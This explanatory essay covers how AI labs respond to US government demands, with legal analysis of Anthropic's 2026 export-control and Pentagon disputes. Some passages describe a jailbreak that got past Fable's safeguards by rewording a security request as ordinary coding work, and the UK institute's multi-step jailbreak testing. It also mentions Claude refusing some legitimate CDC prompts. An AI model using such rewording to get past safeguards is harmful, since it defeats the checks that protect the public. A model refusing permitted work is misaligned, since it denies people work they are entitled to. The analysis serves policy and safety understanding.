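# When AI labs should obey government demands under protest and when they should resist

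## What governments demand of AI labs and how a lab can respond

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models are now good enough at hacking, intelligence work and military planning that governments have begun telling the labs who may use a model and for what. A lab that disagrees has to decide whether to comply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced that decision publicly in two disputes with the US government in 2026.

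On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

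The other dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted these events in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

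### Restricting a model and loosening its limits

A demand is anything a government wants a lab to do, whether or not the law compels it. An order is a demand that claims legal force and carries penalties for disobedience. A request carries no legal penalty, though refusing one can still harm the lab. The June directive was plainly an order. The Pentagon's clause is harder to classify. It started as a contract term proposed by a customer, which a supplier may refuse. Then, at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

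Whether a demand would tighten or loosen the limits on a model matters as much as the demand's legal form. In June the government thought a model was more dangerous than its maker did, and wanted it restricted. In February the government wanted limits loosened, and the maker was more cautious. If a lab obeys a mistaken restriction, its customers lose a product and it loses money. Safety can suffer too, since people who defend computer systems use these models to find flaws. If a lab obeys a mistaken demand to loosen limits, its model is used for tasks it may do badly, and in the Pentagon's case some of those tasks involve killing people. Because these harms differ, a lab can consistently obey one demand and refuse the other.

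A sceptic would point out that in both disputes Anthropic believed it had judged its own models correctly. Hegseth made roughly this complaint when he accused the company of wanting to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon in January that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations.

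Governments also demand users' chat records and limits on what a model may generate. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a discussion of these demands among members of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. Limits on output are another way to restrict a model. Demands for chat records leave the model unchanged but expose its users, so they closely resemble the older disputes over phone and email data.

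### Five responses, and how they combine

Quiet compliance means doing what the government wants without putting an objection on record. Complying under protest means obeying an order while stating that it is wrong or unlawful, and keeping the right to challenge it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is a good example. The company wrote that it was "complying with the government's legal directive" but disagreed with the reasons for it. It objected on grounds of technical judgment and fair process, and called the order a misunderstanding rather than illegal.

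Litigation means asking a court to strike down the demand, or the punishment for defying it. Refusal means declining to do what the government demands and accepting the consequences, as Amodei did on 26 February when he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Withdrawal means ending the product, feature or contract so that the demand no longer applies.

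Refusal and withdrawal are easy to confuse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the department decided it needed a different vendor. If the two sides had parted on those terms, it would have been a withdrawal, probably a quiet one. The June shutdown was compliance, although it looked like a withdrawal. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

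A lab can also bargain, and the result can fall somewhere between compliance and refusal. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published a clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes". It argued that it had used other means to protect the same two limits as Anthropic, and a third on high-stakes automated decisions.

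A lab can refuse and sue, as Anthropic did, with split results so far. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims, while stressing that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from anyone. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. denied Anthropic's petitions in a parallel case under a different statute because it found that the Secretary had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

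A lab can also obey and sue. In *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company that complies with a demand still has a dispute for a judge to decide. Genentech had told MedImmune that the drug that brought in more than 80 percent of MedImmune's sales revenue fell under a Genentech patent, and that MedImmune owed royalties. MedImmune thought the patent invalid, but if it withheld payment and lost, it faced triple damages and a ban on selling the drug. It paid "under protest" and sued. Two lower courts dismissed the case because a licensee who keeps paying is in no danger of being sued. The Supreme Court reversed them, eight to one, and allowed the suit to proceed.

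The dispute was between two private companies, but Justice Antonin Scalia built his opinion on cases about government threats, where he treated the point as settled. In one, from 1923, state law threatened a landowner with forfeiture if he leased his farm to a foreigner, and he could challenge the law without first signing the lease. Scalia wrote that nobody has to "bet the farm" before asking a court what their rights are. The ruling lets a company bring its case, but judges keep wide discretion over whether to issue a declaration of rights, and the company may still lose.

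### What "under protest" does

The everyday case is a disputed tax. A shopkeeper gets a tax bill she believes is unlawful. She can refuse to pay and risk penalties. She can pay and say nothing, but under the traditional rule a person who pays a tax voluntarily cannot get the money back. Or she can pay and state, at the time, that she thinks the tax is unlawful and is paying only because she must. The statement records that she did not pay voluntarily and does not concede the government's right to the money. She can then sue for a refund.

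Robert Chesebrough lost his claim to a tax refund because he had not objected when he paid. In 1900 he bought $600 worth of revenue stamps for a property deed, as a wartime tax law required. About nineteen months later he asked for a refund, and then sued, arguing that the tax was unconstitutional. In *Chesebrough v. United States* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had paid voluntarily and treated his late application as an afterthought.

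The same opinion also shows that writing "under protest" is generally not enough. The payer must also have been under real pressure from some power the government held or threatened to use over them or their property, with no other immediate way out. The protest records that coercion but cannot substitute for it. The judges in *District of Columbia v. McFall*, a tax case on OpenJurist, said a protest serves to give notice of the taxpayer's discontent and to define the taxpayer's grounds. Under the Texas provision that FindLaw reproduces, a taxpayer who intends to sue must define those grounds by sending a written protest with the payment that states every reason in full.

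Commercial law has a similar rule for contracts. New York's *Performance or Acceptance Under Reservation of Rights* (2014) allows a party to perform as the other side demands without losing the rights it explicitly reserves, and the words "under protest" are enough to reserve them. According to the official comment printed with the D.C. Code, the rule is meant to keep a contract running while the parties argue.

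The rules on paying under protest vary. Congress dropped the protest requirement for federal tax refunds in 1924, and under *26 U.S.C. § 7422* taxpayers may now sue for a refund whether or not they paid under protest. In New Mexico, according to the Taxation and Revenue Department's *Protest Office* page, taxpayers may pay an assessed tax and claim a refund, or protest without paying, but may not pay "under protest". A lab's lawyers would have to check what the statute behind each order requires.

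By the reasoning in these cases, a lab that obeys an order backed by penalties can credibly say it acted unwillingly, and it should say so promptly and give its reasons. A lab that complies with a mere request is in a weaker position, even if it protests, because the law left it free to decline. The tax cases also differ in an important way, because a refund largely restores what the shopkeeper lost. A protest can preserve a lab's legal claim, but it doesn't help someone the model has hurt after the lab loosened a limit.

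### How a lab controls what its model does

The controls a lab has determine what it can give up and what it can still enforce after giving in. There are four main controls.

The earliest safeguard is training, in which the lab shapes how a model behaves, including which requests it refuses. The next is safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the traffic and block dangerous requests or answers as they occur. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can defeat both. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot make any model jailbreak-proof. It says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find. It also aims to detect and stop the ones that succeed, which is why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

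The third control is use restrictions, the contract terms that forbid customers from using the model in certain ways. The fourth is the choice of who gets access at all. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show these two controls used alongside classifiers. Mythos is the underlying model, which has powerful hacking abilities, and Fable is the public version, with safeguards meant to keep users away from those abilities.

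These limits can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the government's lawyers later repeatedly brought up the incident in court.

A lab keeps all four of these controls if it hosts the model, because every prompt passes through its computers, but it loses most of them if the customer runs a copy on its own systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what the department types into it. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

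| Control | Lab hosts the model | Customer runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lab can swap in a retrained model | Stays in the copy delivered; lab cannot revise it |
| Safety classifiers | Lab runs and updates them | Lab cannot operate or update them |
| Contract terms | Lab can look for breaches and cut off access | Lab depends on the customer's word, and on the courts |
| Choice of who gets access | Lab can suspend a user at any time | Lab chooses at delivery, and again when the customer wants a newer model |

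So the two restrictions at the centre of the Pentagon dispute were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. But in a memo of 2 March setting out the Pentagon's original case, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could interfere in this way, and noted that the government had since backed away from the claim.

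OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. By its own account, it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers there, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the department breaks it. It argues that this protects its limits better than a usage policy can. The argument is sound on enforcement, since a classifier can block a request that a contract can only prohibit. But the contract bans directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, so the protection depends heavily on how OpenAI sets its classifiers, which outsiders cannot inspect. An internal memo attributed to Amodei, which the government submitted to the California court, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival hours after his company lost the Pentagon's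 business.

### Four questions that decide a case

Is the demand binding? The answer fixes what refusal will cost, and whether obeying under protest preserves anything worth having.

One question is whether the government is mistaken. In June, Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had Anthropic's technical case and very little of the government's. The Pentagon dispute was only partly technical. Engineers can test whether Claude can be trusted to select targets, but whether existing law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance is a political judgment, on which a lab has no special authority.

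The strongest reason for treating the two kinds of demand differently is that some of the harm from obeying can't be undone. Anthropic's customers got their models back in under three weeks. They had lost working time, and the company had lost revenue and perhaps some investors' confidence, but a successful challenge or a government reversal could repair most of the damage. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong target. This difference matters even if the lab is equally sure in both cases that the government has made a mistake.

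The effect of a refusal depends partly on whether another company would comply. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If a less careful supplier steps in, a refusal may keep the lab from taking part but leave the public no safer. If the replacement insists on similar limits, as OpenAI says it did, the refusal may have done the public little harm, and may even have helped the next company to bargain. When the government instead orders a lab to restrict a model, obeying can achieve very little, because customers can get much the same capability from a competitor whose model the government has left alone.

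## Working out whether a demand is legally binding

A lab has to identify the legal power behind a demand to know whether it must obey, and officials often leave that power unclear. In Hegseth's February ultimatum to Anthropic, the contract term had no legal force unless the company signed. But he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and disobeying an order under that act would have carried criminal penalties.

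### Requests

Any official can make an informal request, as the White House did about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but such a request isn't legally binding. A lab that refuses doesn't break the law, so a court usually has nothing to review.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 is in effect a standing request. According to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*, it depends on labs volunteering their models for government testing before release, and companies are unsure what they would gain or give up. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president the power to do so. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because he had no such power. A lab that stays out of a voluntary testing scheme therefore breaks no law, and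 an official who wants to delay or block a release needs a separate power. The Commerce Department used such a power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order.

A request can become unlawful if officials back it with threats. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that was meant to protect young people from obscene books but had no power to ban them. It sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor pulled the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that the state was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat from a public officer.

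The Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations at Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the NRA could sue on those facts. Officials remain free to criticise and persuade, so judges decide whether a message was coercive by considering its wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

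Labs could often show that officials have regulatory power over them, since the government that makes the request also controls their exports and buys their products. But both cases protect speech, so a lab would also have to show that officials were trying to suppress expression, which is harder. A request to hold a model back for a week of security tests may not qualify. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) cites both cases, but it argues that the Pentagon punished the company for what it said in public, and the cases apply more naturally to that claim.

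### Contract terms

A proposed contract term is an offer, and a supplier may turn it down. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That instruction bound the staff who write the contracts but did not oblige any lab to sign one. A lab that refuses normally loses the business and can rarely challenge that loss in court, because the government may choose its vendors, as Anthropic accepts in its brief. The lab may have a claim if officials then punish it for its views.

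A lab that has already signed a contract is in a weaker position. Many federal contracts let the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, order changes within the contract's general scope. If the supplier objects, the standard disputes clause (Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.233-1) requires it to keep working and comply with the officer's decision until the dispute is resolved. The supplier can file a claim with the officer and, if the officer rejects it, appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. A supplier that stops work instead risks having the contract terminated for default and paying the extra cost of a replacement.

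That arrangement works tolerably for disputes about money, because a supplier that wins gets paid later, but it works badly for a use restriction, because the customer could use the model in the disputed way long before any board ruled.

A lab should first check whether the officer has the authority to make the change. Under the standard terms for commercial products, changes require written agreement, so an officer could not delete a use restriction without the lab's signature. A supplier may also refuse a change so large that it amounts to a different contract. A lab would find that harder to argue because the software it delivered would stay the same, and if it refused and was wrong, it would be in breach.

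The government can also end the relationship. In its brief, Anthropic lists the ordinary tools for doing so. An agency can terminate a contract for its own convenience, terminate it for cause after a breach, or negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. In extreme cases it can bar a company from future contracts, but the company gets advance notice and a formal chance to oppose the ban.

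### The two supply-chain statutes

The Pentagon went beyond these tools and used two statutes on supply-chain risk. Anthropic received a letter under each on 4 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). The statutes let officials exclude a supplier, but not force a lab to supply anything or change a model. During a negotiation, they therefore matter as a penalty for refusing.

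Congress enacted what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it worried that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or impair it. These systems include those the military uses in intelligence work, in commanding forces and in weapons.

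Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify committees of Congress. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the statute does not provide the usual hearing for a contractor facing a ban, and supposed that Congress had foreign adversaries in mind. Section 3252 does not require challenges to go to a special court, so Anthropic sued in a federal district court, partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions.

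Congress passed 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in 2018, after scares over the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Its definition of risk is similar but also includes extracting data, and the law covers software and information technology more broadly. Other agency heads can use this power too.

Section 4713 gives the supplier more procedural protection. The department's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend action and identify a significant risk. The Secretary must then notify the supplier, allow it 30 days to respond, and make the same two findings in writing. He may act at once if he decides that an urgent national security interest requires it. Anthropic argues that this exception lets him change the order of the steps but not skip them. A supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the federal appeals court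 in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The two designations also differ in how much they restrict contractors. In his February announcement Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation was much narrower. By Wiley's account, they said that contractors could keep using Claude on non-Pentagon work, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, provided that Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. Section 4713 is broader, and in the Washington case the government said contractors could not use Anthropic's products at all while working on Pentagon contracts. A section 4713 designation can also lead an interagency council to exclude the supplier from the rest of the government,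 though Anthropic had faced no such order by early April.

Both definitions centre on covert sabotage, which fits poorly with a supplier openly refusing a contract term. But the two courts that reviewed the designations reached opposite results, so a lab can't assume the poor fit will protect it.

### Export control directives

An export control directive is a binding order. The Commerce Department issues it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can forbid a company to give foreign persons access to a technology, even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June directive as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. It also warns Anthropic's customers that they might have to act. A company whose coding tool sent requests to Fable 5 in the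 background could have been giving its own foreign staff access to the model.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, anyone who wilfully violates an export order faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Without proving wilfulness, the department can impose a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A lab that kept serving a forbidden model to thousands of foreign users might commit thousands of violations within hours. The department can also ban the company from exporting controlled items.

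Challenging an export control directive is unusually difficult. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can usually set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export control decisions from that kind of review. The main exception is that the department must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil fine. The export law of 1979 also had an exemption, according to a National Academies Press volume on export controls.

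A lab could still argue that the directive violates the Constitution or that the department had no power to issue it. Courts rarely accept the second argument. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company made that argument after the department put it on an export blacklist. The appeals court in Washington required the company to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers and violated a clear and specific command in the statute, which it failed to do.

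Anthropic's main public objection in June was that the government had overreacted to a minor jailbreak. Even if that was right, it would have carried little weight in court, because this statute excludes the ordinary review that would have caught a mistaken technical judgment. The complaint that the government's letter gave no details was somewhat more likely to succeed. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the same appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms. But Ralls had property at stake, and courts have long doubted that anyone has a right to trade with foreigners.

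### The Defense Production Act

A lab can comply with an export ban by switching a model off. But under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can order a company to supply something, and switching the model off may then violate that order.

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act's less forceful information-gathering powers when it required AI companies to report on training and safety tests, under an executive order that the government has since rescinded. The powers to compel supply are in a different part of the Act, Title I. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), who later joined a court filing in support of Anthropic, divides them in two in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The priority power lets the government require a company to fill its orders first for a product that the company already sells. Agencies use it regularly,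 including for software. The broader power lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and has barely used it since.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term is serious for its executives.

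No court has settled whether the Act can force a company to supply a product it does not offer. Some federal agencies assume it can. Rozenshtein contrasts their view with that of James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that Congress would have clearly written such a power into the law if it had wanted one. The Supreme Court has also grown wary of officials who claim vast powers based on vague wording. A Commerce Department regulation lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

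If the government demands the same Claude model without the contract's limits on its use, the dispute is over whether those limits are part of the product. The government can argue that the model is the same and only the conditions of sale differ, and the Act expressly lets the president set conditions when he allocates services. Anthropic can reply that the limits are part of the service, and that it has never supplied a model to anyone without a usage policy. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side is sure to win, but that the Act's broad wording tends to favour the government.

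Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon probably weaken the claim that its restrictions are part of the product, because they vary so much from one customer to another. The military version of its policy already allowed offensive cyber operations, and the company had agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Its best answer is that the two limits in dispute had been in every version the Pentagon used.

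The government's case is weaker if it wants the model retrained. A senior defence official described that aim in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), saying the department would force Anthropic to adapt the model to its needs, without any safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, though the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. A lab could argue that training expresses its values, so compelling it to retrain would violate the First Amendment, but the courts have not decided whether training a model is protected speech. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* called both kinds of demand unprecedented under the Act.

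Because the penalties are criminal, Rozenshtein expects a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that courts can sometimes grant within days. The Defense Production Act also shields the company from liability for what it does to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the section containing this protection among the few that never expire.

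Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. It was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap in early September. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would add five years. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that when the Act lapsed in 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place orders under some existing ones. A lab that receives a production order should therefore check whether the Act was in force on the order's date.

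### Court orders under the All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal judges issue orders they need to carry out their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Judges now consider how closely a company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether investigators need its help. A lab might receive such an order if investigators wanted it to recover a user's data or bypass a safeguard.

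The All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, so it is a weak basis for making a company build something new. When the FBI tried to use it against Apple in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because he thought the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give. Rozenshtein believes the government would be on firmer ground under the Defense Production Act, which does grant a power to compel. But once a judge has signed an order, disobeying it is contempt of court, which the judge can punish with jail or with fines that grow every day. The company can ask the judge to withdraw the order, and it can appeal.

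### Disobeying first and arguing later

Someone who thinks a statute or an agency's order is invalid can usually disobey it and argue in their defence that it is invalid if the government prosecutes. This defence is not available for most court injunctions, even unconstitutional ones.

Two cases from one march in Birmingham, Alabama, show the difference between defying a court order and breaking a law. In April 1963 a state judge ordered civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., not to march without a permit. They marched on Good Friday, and the judge jailed them for contempt. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. It held that the marchers should have asked a court to lift the order before they defied it, even though they had strong arguments against the permit law. The city had separately prosecuted one of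 the leaders, Fred Shuttlesworth, for breaking the permit law. In 1969 the Court overturned his conviction because the law, as it stood at the time of the march, gave officials too much power to stop people from marching.

The *Walker* rule has exceptions. The Court left open the possibility of excusing people who defy a transparently invalid order, or who tried to challenge the order and met delay. People also don't have to obey an order from a court that has no jurisdiction over the matter. By contrast, a company subpoenaed for documents may have to refuse and be held in contempt before it can appeal. This could happen to a lab contesting a demand for chat records.

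A company has little real freedom to defy an agency's order if the penalties are ruinous. The Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railway rates, and railway staff who charged more faced up to five years in prison. The Court held the penalties unconstitutional because they were heavy enough to keep the companies from testing the law in court. It also let a federal judge bar the state's attorney general from enforcing the rates.

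Employees who disobey an export directive to test whether it is valid risk 20 years in prison. When penalties deter a challenge in this way, modern courts ask whether the company has a safer way to get a ruling. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the appeals court in Washington rejected the company's attack on orders to clean up pollution, partly because a judge could excuse a company that had good reason to disobey. A lab under an export directive can obey it and sue immediately, so a court would probably reject an attack on the export penalties too. The lab's best reply would be that Congress has closed off most of the arguments it could bring if it obeyed and sued.

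It is legally safe for a lab to openly refuse a request or a proposed contract term. A lab that defies an agency's order risks losing a later legal challenge, and one that defies a court order usually loses the chance to argue that the order was unlawful.

| Demand | Who can issue it | What it compels | Legal cost of refusing | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any official | Nothing | None | Sue if officials use threats to suppress speech |
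| Proposed contract term | Procurement officials | Nothing until the lab signs | Lost business; possible supply-chain designation | Decline; sue over any unlawful punishment |
| Change to an existing contract | Contracting officer | Performance during the dispute | Termination for default; replacement costs | File a claim, then go to a contract board or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Export control directive | Commerce Department | Cutting off foreign persons | Up to $1 million and 20 years if wilful; civil fines per violation | Constitutional or lack-of-power claims only |
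| Defense Production Act order | President, or an agency acting for him | Supply, possibly on set conditions | Up to $10,000 and one year if wilful | Obey under protest and seek an emergency court order |
| All Writs Act order | Federal judge | Help with a case | Contempt: fines or jail | Ask the judge to withdraw it, then appeal |

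## Checking whether the government is technically wrong

Courts rarely review the technical reasons for an export directive, so a lab that thinks the government is mistaken has to prove it with its own tests. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic showed fairly convincingly that one reported jailbreak had given its finders almost nothing new. But officials were worried that the same method would work on harder targets, and Anthropic did much less to show that it wouldn't.

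### What Amazon found and what officials inferred

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch on 9 June. Anthropic later asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, to review their paper, which she describes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they reworded the request as ordinary programming work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the flaws had been fixed.

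A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that Fable in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may have counted that code among the test scripts, since one way to check a repair is to try the attack.

Officials drew a much larger conclusion. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities. The fear was reasonable, because only Fable's safeguards keep the public away from those abilities. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if those safeguards are easy to bypass, Fable could pose the kind of risk that would prompt governments to intervene if it came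 from another technology.

But a filter can miss one reworded request and still block others. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would get only those through. To justify the officials' conclusion, someone had to show that the method also worked on dangerous requests.

The other companies may have had such evidence. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five of them called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not report what they had found. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every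 lab's frontier models, not just Fable.

### Anthropic's replication tests

A lab can check whether a jailbreak matters by giving the same task to weaker models that anyone can already use. If those models also succeed, an attacker gains little from the jailbreak. Anthropic had tested GPT-5.5 and some other models this way by the evening of the order, and it tested more over the next two weeks.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same flaws as Fable. They could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, as could the other five models Anthropic tried: GPT-5.4 and the older or smaller Claude models Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

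This is good evidence that withdrawing Fable did not stop anyone from learning about these particular flaws or obtaining this exploit. But a test that every model passes can't show which models are stronger. Some of the flaws were also already public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Officials feared the flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what they could have obtained with a harder target.

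A better test would start with flaws that Mythos finds and Opus 4.8 misses, in code that no model has seen before. Testers would then try several wordings of the jailbreak on Fable and record how much human help it needed. The officials would be right if Fable found about as many of the flaws as Mythos, and Anthropic would be right if Fable did no better than Opus. Anthropic has all three models, but its post does not describe such a test.

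The closest public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested the launch version of Fable. According to SC Media, AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to malicious tasks in which the model used software tools over several steps. It did not get Fable to complete a long attack. AISI described these as interim results from a compressed schedule and warned against using the time taken to measure the strength of the safeguards.

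AISI's result supports the government's worry better than Amazon's paper does, because the testers got help with exploitation and went beyond single answers. But it also suggests a limit, because AISI did not get Fable to link several flaws into a complete attack by itself in the time it had, and that ability is what made Mythos alarming.

### The government's case

Officials have said more in public about Anthropic's attitude than about the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, gave the fullest account in a post on X the day after the order. Fortune (2026) reports him as saying that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access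 after sweeping US order* quotes him as saying the administration was "frankly bewildered" that a company so vocal about safety would not comply with a safety request. According to Tom's Hardware, he also denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

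Other officials were angrier. In Axios' *They screwed us*, one said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first response was that "this is not a real issue". A White House official said "our hands were tied". Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to Fox Business, the government had also made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order on AI.

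People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say the first call contained no technical details, only a demand to take the models down within 90 minutes.

These accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic spent that Friday arguing that the finding was trivial, which an official who had just asked for a fix could easily have taken as a refusal. By 30 June the company had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, though that figure does not cover other techniques. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking it but right about the trade-off, since Anthropic concedes that the new classifier wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging.

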